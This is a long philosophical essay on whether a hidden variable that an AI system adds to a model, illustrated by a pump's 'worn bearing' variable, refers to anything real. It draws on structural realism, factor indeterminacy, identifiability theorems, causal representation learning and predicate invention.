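Some philosophers think that a term can refer to a thing because the thing caused people to introduce the term, even if much of what they believe about it is false. Psillos combined this causal account with description, proposing that a theoretical term refers to whatever has the basic properties that produce the phenomena the term was meant to explain. He argued from this that nineteenth-century physicists who wrote about the ether were referring to the electromagnetic field. By the same reasoning, "worn" could refer to whatever condition makes the alarms fire, even if the AI system's probabilities for it are slightly wrong.

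This makes reference more robust, but alarms have many causes. A scored bearing creates friction, friction heats the housing, and the housing warms the sensor, so each of these conditions produces the heat alarm. "The cause of the alarms" could refer to any of them, or to a shared power surge. To single out the bearing, the description has to specify the kind of cause, as in "the fault in a moving part that makes both alarms fire". That description relies on natural kinds and anchors.

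Reference also passes from speaker to speaker. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they learned the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who had. When a language model writes the label "bearing worn", does the label inherit its reference in this way? Rhee (2026) reviews the debate in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Mandelkern and Linzen say yes, because a model's training text consists of words with histories of use that connect them to things, and Koch has developed a similar argument for names. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Saul Kripke's account, the main source of this tradition, requires a speaker to intend to use a name as others use it. It denies that externalism alone exempts a language model from this requirement.

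Rhee accepts that reference can pass through language but thinks "hooking onto" an object is too simple a picture. We judge that someone refers to Paris from a pattern of use, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answering questions, and accepting corrections. Rhee calls such a pattern a *referential profile* and argues that training turns traces of human profiles into numerical relations inside the model. The result would be a derivative kind of reference, without perception or understanding. Rhee takes the discovery of internal features that track particular entities as indirect evidence for this. The evidence is suggestive, but such features might instead track only how people write about those entities.

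Even if the label refers to wear, Z may not, because the condition that fits the log may still be a power surge. The label's inherited reference only helps a reviewer decide what to check.

Rhee reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in their 2026 paper on the "vector grounding problem", set two conditions for a system's internal states. A state refers to something if, first, it stands in the right causal and informational relation to that thing and, second, the system's history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information. Neither direct perception nor relations among words is necessary or sufficient on its own. An added variable can meet the first condition by accident and fail the second. For example, Murphy's agent keeps a hidden compartment because it improves predictions of blood glucose, not because it carries information about some organ.

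### A match that a system uses

The idea of function also leads to a direct reply to Newman. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, observes that structural matches are everywhere, so a match alone cannot make one thing represent another. Most theorists who ground representation in structure also require that the system use the match and that its success at some task depend on how good the match is.

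The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" is most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections corresponds to the layout of the surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the network can run "offline" and use these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If that is right, a rat whose connections matched the layout badly would choose bad routes. The same connections might match the positions of distant asteroids just as well mathematically, but that match would not help the rat find anything.

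Language models have many such matches. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues took the internal states that colour words produced in three models and compared them with a standard scale of perceived colour. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar states, a modest but statistically significant match. In another study, Gurnee and Tegmark could read the dates and places of events from a model's internal states. These results are compatible with a match to the world or to text. If people write about turquoise and navy in similar contexts, a model that captured only those contexts would still resemble the colour scale.

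Williams divides the question of use into two. The first is whether processing in the model is sensitive to the internal relations at all. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to their internal state, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they inserted the same vector while a model was processing other countries, it often produced the right capital or made it a more likely answer, but in 37% of cases it had no effect. This makes sensitivity plausible for the relation between countries and capitals but is little evidence about other relations, so Williams wants each one tested separately.

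The second is whether success depends on a match with the world, which depends on the system's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at giving facts but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams determines the task from the system's history. A frog snaps at small dark flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually food, so catching food counts as success. Pre-training on text rewards a language model for likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for being correct, in which case the task includes getting the facts right.

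Williams proposes to decide between the two matches by changing them separately. Researchers would adjust a model's internal states to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the pairs that occur together most often in text, such as Australia with Sydney, and compare the effects on the model's success. Chen and colleagues came close to this test in 2023. When they pushed two models' internal states away from a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the states towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. But both models had only learned to predict text, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have scored how probable the answers were rather than how accurate. They also did not test the match with text. Williams concludes that language models could represent the real world in this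 sense, but that nobody has yet shown which parts of it they do represent.

The same test would give Z a meaning that its equations do not supply. Suppose a program uses Z to schedule pump repairs, and its developers kept the program because breakdowns became rarer. Mechanics open a sample of pumps and record the condition of each bearing and shaft. Researchers then correct the values of Z to match the bearings in one trial and the shafts in another. If the first correction prevents more breakdowns than the second, Z stands for bearing wear by this criterion. If the developers kept the program only because it reproduced the alarm log, the correction might not help, and Z would represent at most a pattern in the alarms.

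Success can distinguish only what matters to the task, so if bent shafts and scored bearings cause the same breakdowns and need the same repair, success doesn't settle which one Z stands for. That may not matter for repairs. The more serious difficulty for a new variable is that it has no record of success. An AI system can add Z today and a verifier can use it in a proof tomorrow, before there has been time for use to confirm what Z stands for.

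### Accepting Newman's result

Some philosophers accept the mathematics but deny that it undermines structural realism. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, compares the structural realist with someone who has piles of 133 and 123 objects. Arithmetic alone implies that 133 + 123 = 256, but counting the piles and finding 256 objects still tells us something about the world. Likewise, set theory guarantees that some relation has the structure W, but a scientist who arrives at W from observation has still learned something, because observation selected W from all the structures that set theory allows.

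The comparison is not quite fair to Newman, because only one number is right for the piles, whereas the unobserved things have every structure that their number allows. On Votsis's account, W is singled out because relations among observed things have it and Russell assumes that relations among their unobserved causes have the same structure. Votsis calls this assumption questionable but notes that Newman did not attack it. Much of the informative content is therefore in the link between observed and unobserved relations, which in effect serves as an anchor. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, similarly blames the charge of triviality on neglect of the role of observation.

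Votsis also thinks that nobody can fix what a word refers to better than structure does. He relies on W. V. Quine, who argued that pointing at things never quite settles what a word refers to, and that explaining a word in other words only moves the question to those words. Like Putnam's permutations, Quine's argument casts no more doubt on Z than on "vibration alarm". If an engineer accepts an alarm's wiring as showing what "vibration alarm" refers to, then by the same standard, opening the pump would show what "worn bearing" refers to.

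According to Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, the force of Newman's objection depends on how we read Russell. If Russell claimed only that some relations satisfy the theory once variables replace all its terms, he claimed little more than how many things there are. If he claimed that we know the structure of the actual relations but not which things they relate, then we know a great deal, as we would from a map of an unnamed city, and Newman's objection merely restates structural realism.

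Smithson offers the most specific defence, which builds on the usual reason for believing in structure, the *No Miracles Argument*. According to this argument, a theory's successful new predictions would be a miracle if the theory had nothing right. Fresnel's theory, for example, correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. A structural realist who accepts the argument believes that some relations have the structure and that the argument supports those relations. It doesn't support arbitrary sets of pairs, because they had no part in predicting the spot. Smithson therefore adds to the Ramsey sentence a predicate N, meaning "the No Miracles Argument directly supports this", and keeps this meaning fixed, because a quantified N would be as easy to satisfy as any other term.

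Smithson has to say "directly" because one might otherwise use the argument to support only the number of unobservable objects and let set theory supply the relations. He replies that the relations support the number, as when astronomers learn from the arrangement of the planets that there are eight. He also denies that N reveals what the relations are, since one can know that the argument supports whatever property plays the role without knowing which property that is. So the defence makes the existence claim substantial but does not fix a meaning for the term beyond "whatever plays the role and explains the success".

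As Smithson says, the defence is only as good as the No Miracles Argument. Bas van Fraassen explained the success of current theories by selection, since unsuccessful ones disappear. Others object that nobody knows how common true theories are among successful ones. AI systems add another reason for doubt, because they can fit data closely without predicting anything new. The alarm log contains only three independent numbers, and a model with one hidden two-valued variable has five adjustable parameters, so it would be no miracle for the model to match the log even if Z stood for nothing. Even successful new predictions support a model as a whole, not each part of it. Murphy's rate law, for example, predicted new experiments well although it contained three factors that did not belong in it.

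### Comparing theories instead

All these repairs keep the Ramsey sentence, or something like it, as the statement of a theory's structure. Dewar argues in *Ramsey equivalence* that no version of it states the structure correctly. If Ramsey sentences captured structural content, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. But whatever the quantifiers are taken to range over, this test gives the wrong answer for some pair of theories.

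If the variables in a Ramsey sentence range over all sets, theories count as equivalent whenever they agree about the base variables and the number of objects. If they range over an arbitrary family of sets, whether two theories count as equivalent depends on wording, as it did with "worn" and "not sound". A compromise is to admit only families that contain every set definable from their members. This handles that pair but wrongly treats the following two theories as equivalent. Theory A introduces the term "worn" and makes no claim about it. Theory B introduces "worn" and "noisy" and claims that every worn pump is noisy. B claims more than A, but its Ramsey sentence requires only two sets, the first contained in the second, and the same set can be used for both. Both Ramsey sentences are therefore automatically true.

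Dewar traces the failure to the fact that Ramsey sentences do not capture whether translations between two theories undo each other. One can translate B into A by reading both "worn" and "noisy" as A's "worn", and translate A into B by reading "worn" as "worn". Each translation turns true claims of one theory into true claims of the other. But translating from B to A and back turns "noisy" into "worn", so a pump that was noisy without being worn no longer counts as noisy. With "worn" and "sound", the round trip returns every term to its original meaning. Narrowing the family of sets would not help, because Dewar shows that this tends to separate theories that are only rewordings of each other.

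He proposes that we stop looking for a sentence that contains only a theory's structure and instead state when two theories have the same structure. A plausible criterion is that each theory can be translated into the other, and the translations undo each other and leave the observational vocabulary unchanged. This does not fix what an added variable stands for, but it can help reviewers compare models. If two AI systems extend the same model of a pump with differently named variables, reviewers can hold the base variables fixed and look for a pair of translations that undo each other. If such a pair exists, the extended models differ only in wording. If not, at least one of them contains a distinction that the other lacks, which reviewers can then examine.

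## What data can settle about a latent variable

The variable Z in the model of the single pump came with probabilities instead of axioms, and the model has to reproduce how often each combination of alarms occurs. Even an endless log of the two alarms would leave Z almost entirely undetermined.

### A coin in place of the bearing

Suppose that at the end of each period an engineer reads the two alarms and then tosses a biased coin. The coin lands heads with probability 0.953 if both alarms fired, 0.2 if only one did, and 0.003 if neither did. These are the probabilities that the model gives for Z = 1 in the same situations. Let C = 1 stand for heads. Both alarms fire in 17% of periods, exactly one in 18%, and neither in 65%, so

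P(C = 1) = 0.162 + 0.036 + 0.002 = 0.2

P(V = 1 | C = 1) = (0.162 + 0.018) / 0.2 = 0.9

P(V = 1 and H = 1 | C = 1) = 0.162 / 0.2 = 0.81 = 0.9 × 0.9

The heat and vibration alarms have the same rate. After tails, each fires at a rate of 0.1, and both fire together at a rate of 0.01. The alarms are therefore independent given the coin, and C satisfies every equation that the model contains for Z. But the engineer could toss the coin miles from any pump, and she tosses it after the alarms have fired, so it cannot have caused them.

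The construction works for every probabilistic model. Write X for all the base variables and Z for whatever the AI system added. The model's joint distribution always splits into two factors:

p(x, z) = p(x) × p(z | x)

If a model gets the distribution of the base variables X right, anyone who observes x can draw a value z from p(z | x), and z will have exactly the joint distribution with X that the model specifies. So, given a source of random numbers, the Ramsey sentence "there is a quantity with this joint distribution" is true exactly when the model gets the frequencies of the base variables right. This is the probabilistic counterpart of Ketland's theorem, which assumes enough unobservable objects instead of a source of random numbers.

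The coin is connected to the bearing only through the alarms. If Z is wear, the coin and the bearing still agree in about 92% of periods, because both are correlated with the alarms. A mechanic who opened the pump would find the disagreements in the other 8%, but the log doesn't show them.

### Common causes are always available

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle could be used to argue that the model makes a substantial claim, namely that something lies behind both alarms and accounts for their correlation. Under this principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they are independent once we know whether it is present. The principle is a reasonable guide for research, but its formal part rules out almost nothing.

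Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that a list of two-valued variables has a joint probability distribution if and only if there is a further variable that makes them all independent once its value is known. They built the further variable from the outcomes themselves. For the pump, let λ equal 1 when both alarms fire, 2 when only vibration does, 3 when only heat does and 4 when neither does. Once we know λ, we know whether each alarm is on or off, and variables whose values are certain are independent. Conversely, if such a further variable exists, averaging over its values produces a joint distribution. According to *Causality and Symmetry*, a later paper by Suppes, a joint distribution is also the only requirement for variables with more than two values.

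Some sets of correlations have no joint distribution. For example, three on/off switches cannot all disagree with one another, because at least two must be in the same position. Such cases arise in quantum mechanics, where physicists cannot make all the measurements at once and must assemble the correlations from separate experiments. A maintenance log that records every alarm in the same period always gives a joint distribution, so for that log the claim "there is a common cause in the formal sense" cannot be false. Suppes and Zanotti admitted that the "artificial character" of their variable severely limits its scientific interest.

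Limiting the number of values Z can take makes the claim less trivial. If Z has two values and there are n alarms, the model has 2n + 1 adjustable numbers: P(Z = 1) and two rates for each alarm. The log gives 2ⁿ − 1 independent frequencies. With two alarms there are five adjustable numbers and three frequencies, with three alarms there are seven of each, and with four alarms there are nine adjustable numbers and fifteen frequencies. With four alarms, most possible logs would therefore contradict the model. If an AI system's model passes that test, it has correctly predicted something about the alarms, though a coin with suitable odds would still satisfy its equations.

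### Which numbers the alarms determine

We can ask what Z is, and also whether the data fix the numbers that the model attaches to it. A parameter is *identifiable* if any two of its values give different distributions for the observed variables. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) stress in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the question assumes we know that distribution exactly. If a parameter is not identifiable, more observations of the same variables will not determine its value.

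With two alarms, the numbers for Z are not identifiable. Let π be P(Z = 1) and let d be the difference between an alarm's rate when Z = 1 and its rate when Z = 0. The log fixes each alarm's overall rate at 0.26, and it fixes the surplus of joint firings over what independent alarms would produce at 0.17 − 0.0676 = 0.1024. In the model, that surplus equals π(1 − π)d². Hence

d = 0.32 / √(π(1 − π))

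and the alarm's two rates are 0.26 + (1 − π)d and 0.26 − πd. If π = 0.2, we get the original rates of 0.9 and 0.1. If π = 0.3, the rates are 0.749 and 0.051, and the model reproduces the same log. Every π between about 0.16 and 0.40 works, since it keeps both rates between 0 and 1.

The choice matters to anyone who uses Z:

| Alarms that fire | Probability of Z = 1 in the 0.2 model | Probability of Z = 1 in the 0.3 model |
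|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 99% |
| One | 20% | 63% |
| Neither | 0.3% | 2.9% |

After a single alarm, an engineer with the 0.2 model would probably leave the pump alone, while an engineer with the 0.3 model would probably open it. No record of these two alarms can show which engineer is right.

A third alarm of the same kind, say for noise, settles the matter. If it has the same two rates as the others and is independent of them given Z, the probability that all three fire is

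0.0974 + 0.0328 × (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

This frequency falls steadily as π rises, so each observed value corresponds to only one value of π. It is 14.7% in the 0.2 model and 12.6% in the 0.3 model. Because a finite log contains sampling error, it takes roughly 1,200 periods for this gap to reach twice the standard error of the measured frequency.

One ambiguity remains, because the two values of Z can be exchanged without changing any prediction about the alarms. After the exchange, P(Z = 1) = 0.8 and each alarm has a rate of 0.1 when Z = 1 and 0.9 when Z = 0. Statisticians call this "label swapping", and a hidden variable with r values has r! possible labellings. Allman and colleagues do not count it against identifiability, because it rarely interferes with estimating the parameters. It matters more if a program takes Z = 1 to mean "worn", since the alarm frequencies are equally compatible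 with "sound".

The general theorem behind the three-alarm result comes from the statistician Joseph Kruskal. Suppose Z has r values and three observed variables are independent given Z. For each observed variable, make a table with one row for each value of Z, listing the probabilities of the variable's outcomes. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number I such that every choice of I rows is linearly independent. If the ranks of the three tables satisfy

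I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

the data fix all the parameters up to label swapping. For r = 2 the right-hand side is 6, so each table needs rank 2, which means that each alarm must respond differently to the two values of Z. If the noise alarm fires equally often whether Z is 0 or 1, its table has rank 1, the sum is 5, and the third alarm has not helped.

Allman and colleagues extend the result to longer lists of observed variables by grouping them into three bundles. They show that if the hidden variable has r values, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 two-valued observed variables are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three alarms are therefore enough for a hidden variable with two values, five for one with three or four values, and seven for one with five to eight. These guarantees are *generic*, meaning that the parameter values for which they fail form a set of measure zero, so parameters picked at random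 would almost surely fall outside it.

Counting parameters is not a reliable substitute for such a theorem. Allman and colleagues cite Leo Goodman's example of a model in which a hidden variable with three values lies behind four two-valued observed variables. The model has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 independent frequencies in the data, but the distributions it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values yield the same frequencies.

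The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the number of hidden values is known, and Allman and colleagues say that finding it is a separate problem. If an AI system may choose the number freely, the construction of Suppes and Zanotti always supplies an alternative with one value for each pattern of alarms. The second assumption is that the alarms are independent given Z. This is false if two sensors share a faulty cable as well as a bearing, and the unique numbers the theorem gives then describe neither the cable nor the bearing.

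With three alarms, the log determines the coin's odds uniquely, up to an exchange of heads and tails. The odds are 99.5% after three firings, 69% after two, 2.7% after one and 0.03% after none. The log still does not determine whether Z is a coin.

### Factor indeterminacy

Psychologists met the same problem in *factor analysis*, which Charles Spearman developed in the early twentieth century to study intelligence. The method explains correlations among test scores by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. The mathematician Edwin B. Wilson noticed in 1928 that a factor remains undetermined even when every coefficient in the model is known.

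Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, works through an example with four tests x₁ to x₄ and one factor f. Each score has a variance of 1, and the model is

x₁ = 0.8f + e₁, x₂ = 0.6f + e₂, x₃ = 0.5f + e₃, x₄ = 0.4f + e₄

where the errors e₁ to e₄ are uncorrelated with f and with each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their coefficients, for example 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the first two. Let f̂ be the best linear estimate of f from the four scores. It is unique and easy to calculate, but its variance is only 0.74, whereas f should have a variance of 1. Every candidate for f therefore has the form

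f = f̂ + u

where u has a variance of 0.26 and is uncorrelated with all four scores. Anything that meets this condition will do, and a table of random numbers can supply it. Johnson compares a u with a symmetric bell-shaped distribution and a u with a long tail on one side. If f is an ability, the bell-shaped version spreads it evenly around the average, while the long-tailed version implies a small group of exceptionally able people. The scores fit both equally well.

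Johnson proves that, if the model holds, we cannot drop u and take f̂ itself as the factor. The factor and the four errors are five nonconstant, mutually uncorrelated quantities, and five such quantities cannot all be weighted sums of four scores. The factor must therefore include a part that is not determined by the scores, much as the coin needed randomness that the alarms did not supply.

The correlation between rival candidates measures how serious the problem is. If two candidates have unrelated u's, the candidates correlate at 0.74. In the worst case, one u is the negative of the other and the candidates correlate at 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Two researchers could then agree on the model, the coefficients and the data but rank many people differently.

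In *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, Steiger separates factor indeterminacy from two other problems. The first is that the coefficients may not be identifiable, and they never are for one factor behind two tests, which is the linear counterpart of the pump with two alarms. The second is that several factors can be rotated into new combinations that fit equally well. Factor indeterminacy remains when neither problem arises, and it would remain even if psychologists had tested the whole population.

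Defenders of factor analysis correctly reply that adding tests reduces the problem. If every test has a coefficient of 0.7, the lowest possible correlation between two candidates for the factor is 0.81 with ten tests and 0.98 with a hundred. Steiger objects to letting the number of tests go to infinity, because this assumes that all future tests measure the same factor, and nobody can specify such an infinite collection without circularity. In his view, a factor is determined only as far as the present data determine it. For an AI system's variable, the reply is stronger than Steiger allows, since engineers can often install more sensors. But they should judge the variable by the sensors they have, and they can calculate how far two candidates could differ.

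Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, reports that few textbooks mention this indeterminacy and that many researchers do not know about it.

### Several hidden variables and nonlinear models

Matters get worse when a model contains several hidden variables and the measurements depend on them nonlinearly, as they do in most neural networks. Suppose the condition of a pump depends on wear W and misalignment M, which are independent and have standard normal distributions. Define

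S = (W + M)/√2 and D = (W − M)/√2

S and D are also independent and standard normal, and together they determine W and M. Any sensor reading that is a function of W and M is therefore also a function of S and D, so a model with S and D fits every possible record as well as a model with W and M. A mechanic can repair wear, but S is not the condition of any part of the pump.

If W and M are not normal, one can stretch each one's scale until it is normal, mix the two as before, and undo the stretching. A flexible nonlinear model allows this stretching, unlike a linear one. This is one way to see why, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999, the data do not identify even independent hidden variables without extra assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts from that result. The problem is harder still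 if the hidden variables may also influence each other.

Researchers in *causal representation learning* look for assumptions and experiments that remove this freedom. They want to recover hidden causes, and the causal links among them, from low-level measurements such as pixels. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual standard of success. Let Z₁* to Zₙ* be the true hidden variables and Z₁ to Zₙ the learned ones. The true variables are identifiable if, for every j,

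Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j))

where π is now a reordering of the list and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. So each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable, though perhaps under a different number and on a different scale. A weaker standard asks only that groups of learned variables correspond to groups of true ones. *TRACE* (2026) explains why the stronger standard does not ask for more: observations alone cannot fix the order of the hidden variables, nor the scale of each one, nor any nonlinear stretching of that scale.

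### Forcing a variable to change

Experiments can distinguish models that observation cannot. The two alarms could be correlated without any Z if, for example, the vibration alarm switches on an auxiliary motor whose warmth sometimes sets off the heat alarm. To test this, the engineer can disable the vibration alarm. If a common cause sets off both alarms, the heat alarm will still fire in 26% of periods. If the vibration alarm drives the heat alarm, that rate will fall to the rate previously seen in periods without a vibration alarm, 0.09 / 0.74, or about 12%. She can test for influence in the other direction by disabling the heat alarm and watching the vibration alarm.

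These experiments change only base variables, so they test the model's causal structure, not what Z stands for. To test a candidate for Z, she has to change the candidate. The model predicts that if something sets Z to 0, each alarm will fire in 10% of periods and both will fire together in 1%. Turning the coin to tails leaves each alarm's rate at 26%, so the coin fails the test. Fitting new bearings sets wear to zero. If the rates then fall to 10%, wear passes the test. If they stay at 26%, wear was not the cause, and a shared power surge becomes a better candidate.

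An operation can be useful even if it doesn't set Z to a known value. If it affects the alarms only through Z, it changes each alarm's rate by d times the change in P(Z = 1). In the pump model d is the same for both alarms, so their rates must rise or fall by equal amounts. If a new lubricant cuts heat alarms from 26% to 15% and leaves vibration alarms at 26%, it cannot have worked through Z alone. Statisticians have developed similar formal tests for factor analysis, and VanderWeele's *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* (2024) uses them to question the assumption that a factor causes the scores.

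### What interventions and varied environments identify

Recent theorems, which distinguish two kinds of intervention, state how many a researcher needs and what remains undetermined afterwards. A *hard* or *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its own causes, as when a mechanic fits a new bearing regardless of how much dirt was in the oil. A *soft* intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting them off. For example, making the bearing from a harder alloy slows wear, but dirt in the oil still affects it.

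*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews the basic result, which Squires and colleagues proved in 2023. If the hidden variables influence each other linearly and the measurements are a linear, one-to-one function of them, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the model, and in the worst case it is also necessary. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) adds that the order and scale of the hidden variables still remain undetermined unless we assume more about the variables.

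Soft interventions determine less than hard ones, because a learned variable may then be a mixture of a true variable and its *ancestors*, the variables upstream of it. Researchers may also not know how many variables an intervention affected. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports that, with linear measurements, hard interventions on several unknown variables at once can identify all the variables up to order and scale, while soft ones identify them only up to mixing with their ancestors.

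Ng and colleagues try to do without controlled interventions. They assume that the same system runs in many environments, that its causal mechanisms differ between environments, and that the way hidden variables produce measurements stays the same. The researcher need not know which mechanisms changed, which is realistic, since it is hard to know what an intervention has changed when the variables are hidden. The measurements may be any smooth one-to-one function of the hidden variables. But each hidden variable must be a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, these functions must not all be linear, and the environments must differ enough.

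Under these conditions they recover the whole causal graph and identify each hidden variable up to its order in the list and mixing with its *surrounding parents*, the direct causes that also directly cause everything the variable causes. Suppose dirt in the oil causes wear, wear causes play in the shaft, and dirt has no direct effect on play. Dirt is not a surrounding parent of wear, so the learned version of wear depends on wear alone. Wear is a surrounding parent of play because play causes nothing further in the model, so the learned version of play may mix the two.

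| What researchers can vary | Assumptions | Hidden variables identified up to | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nonlinear measurements | No useful limit | Open |
| Each hidden variable, by a hard intervention | Linear influences and measurements | Order and scale | Complete |
| Each hidden variable, by a soft intervention | Linear influences and measurements | Mixing with ancestors | Only which variables are upstream of which |
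| Many environments, with unknown changes | Nonlinear influences with normal noise, one-to-one measurements | Order, scale, stretching and mixing with surrounding parents | Complete |

The number of environments needed grows with the graph. The chain of dirt, wear and play needs at least 14 by the formula of Ng and colleagues, and it would need at least 18 if dirt and play were separate causes of wear. In their experiments on simulated data with three hidden variables, the learned variables matched the true ones, as the theorem predicts. Ng and colleagues leave real data for later work. An operator with hundreds of pumps in different climates might have enough variety, but one with five pumps in a single hall would not.

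Such a theorem requires the measurements to be a one-to-one function of the hidden variables, which also limits what it can show about a new quantity. One can then calculate the hidden variables from the measurements, so an identified variable of this kind is a formula in the base variables, as Beth's theorem requires of a variable that first-order axioms fix completely. In the coin example, a calculator that reads the sensors and displays a number can replace the coin. The number has the right distribution in every environment, but changing the display still does nothing to the pump.

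### What remains open

Suppose every condition holds and the engineer has identified Z up to relabelling. She knows how often Z = 1, how each alarm responds, and what happens to the alarms when Z changes. Any cause with the same effects fits this knowledge equally well. For example, a new bearing removes both the scoring and the friction that the scoring causes, so replacing the bearing cannot show which of the two Z stands for. Extra grease might reduce the friction but leave the scoring, so an experiment with grease could distinguish them.

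Z may also cover two faults, such as bent shafts and scored bearings, if both set off the alarms at the same rates. If every repair is an overhaul that replaces both parts, no intervention will show that Z covers two faults until someone replaces one part at a time.

An identifiability theorem establishes which models within a stated family can produce the same data, but not whether the family includes the process that produced them. The assumption that it does is often the weakest part of the case for an AI system's variable, because the system proposes the family, including the number of hidden variables and which of them may influence which. Checks on data not used to propose the family can refute it, but other families could pass the same checks.

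### Does invariance mark what is real?

In *Against All Likelihood*, David Lopez-Paz proposes a way to choose among models that fit equally well. He argues that high probability under the training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, and that a better sign of truth is *invariance*, or staying the same across all relevant changes of situation. The idea comes partly from physics. In Newtonian mechanics, adding the same velocity to everything makes no observable difference, so many philosophers of physics regard only relative velocities as real and absolute velocity as a product of the description.

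The argument is convincing when applied to relabelling. Whether the worn state is numbered 1 or 0 changes when we swap the labels, so no fact about the pump corresponds to it. In the row of sealed plates, the individual temperatures change when we rescale them, but the difference between plates 1 and 2 stays twice the difference between plates 2 and 3. The data can't settle anything that varies under an allowed relabelling. The data also can't settle some things that stay the same under relabelling, because the coin has all the same relabelling-invariant properties as Z.

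Invariance across environments is a stronger test, and it does distinguish the coin from Z. Suppose a second plant has older pumps, so P(Z = 1) = 0.5, while each alarm still responds to Z at the rates 0.9 and 0.1. Both alarms now fire in 41% of periods, exactly one in 18% and neither in 41%. If the engineer tosses the coin with the same odds for each alarm pattern as before, it lands heads in 43% of periods instead of 50%, and the vibration alarm's rate given heads is 95.5% instead of 90%. Unlike its response to Z, the alarm's "response" to the coin therefore changes between plants. The coin's dependence on the alarms stays the same, which matches the true causal order, since the alarms determine how she tosses it.

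She can still make the coin satisfy the model's equations in both plants by changing its odds in the second to 98.8%, 50% and 1.2%. As with the patchwork property, ruling this out requires assuming that a single mechanism operates throughout. That assumption is reasonable, but the frequencies cannot establish it. It also doesn't rule out rivals that really are causes. If power surges set off both alarms at the same rates in both plants, they meet the requirement as well as wear does.

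Lopez-Paz illustrates the principle with a case in which all the variables are observed. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in every environment. For predicting Y from X₂, it is 0.67 when the noise in X₁ and Y has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.89 when it is 2. So the invariant predictor is the causal one. The example is sound, but nobody can adjust X₂ to make its coefficient invariant, because people measure X₂. An added variable can be adjusted in this way until somebody ties it to a measurement or an operation.

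Lopez-Paz also acknowledges that the principle does not specify the changes across which truth should be invariant. He follows the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that scientists discover the facts and the relevant changes together, using each to correct the other. The principle has so far had modest success in machine learning. In 2019, he and others used it to build a training method, *invariant risk minimization*, which looks for features of the data from which the same predictor is best in every environment. There was only limited evidence that this method does better than ordinary training.

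He now suggests asking a language model to propose varied contexts for a question and keeping the part of its answers that stays the same across them. He warns that contexts from a single model are not independent sources, so they cannot reveal errors that run through all of its training data. The same caution applies when an AI system adds a variable to a model and also selects the plants in which to test it. If the system's training text attributes every double alarm to a worn bearing, the system may never propose a plant with sound bearings and an unstable power supply, though a mechanic who has worked in such a plant would.

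## Matching an AI's variable to a concept people already have

Even if the engineer has learned everything she can about Z from alarms and repairs, she still has to connect it with a concept that mechanics use, such as a scored bearing, before she can tell a mechanic what to look for. AI safety researchers call the general form of this task the *ontology identification problem*. An AI system may organise its model of the world in its own way, so people have to find out where, if anywhere, their own concepts appear in it.

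Several research groups have built programs that introduce their own variables, and the groups have used very different methods to decide what those variables meant.

### Invented predicates

In *inductive logic programming*, a program receives background facts along with positive and negative examples of a concept, and searches for logical rules that separate the two. Some of these programs can also invent a predicate, a new term that makes the rules shorter or makes them possible at all. In the standard example, a program has to learn "grandparent" from "mother" and "father". Without a new term it needs four rules, one for each combination, such as a mother's father. With a new term it can write

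grandparent(A, B) if inv(A, C) and inv(C, B)

inv(A, B) if mother(A, B)

inv(A, B) if father(A, B)

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) points out that one can read "inv" as "parent". This reading is safe because anyone who understands "mother" and "father" can check it, since the last two rules define "inv" explicitly in those terms. Interpretation is harder for a program that Inoue and colleagues described in 2010. It introduces a new predicate as an existentially quantified variable, as a Ramsey sentence does. The program could work out where a missing relation belonged, but people had to say what the relation was.

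Language models can now suggest the names. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, removed the names from sets of logical rules and asked seven models to supply new ones. Four models and 14 people then scored the suggestions. The stronger models named nearly all the family relations correctly, while three smaller ones found few or none of the names. One arithmetic predicate meant "is a divisor of", and the models acting as judges preferred "divisible", which reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 and 12 is divisible by 3. The human judges gave the correct name the highest score. But eight of the 14 gave full or half marks to the wrong name "ancestor" for one of the family relations.

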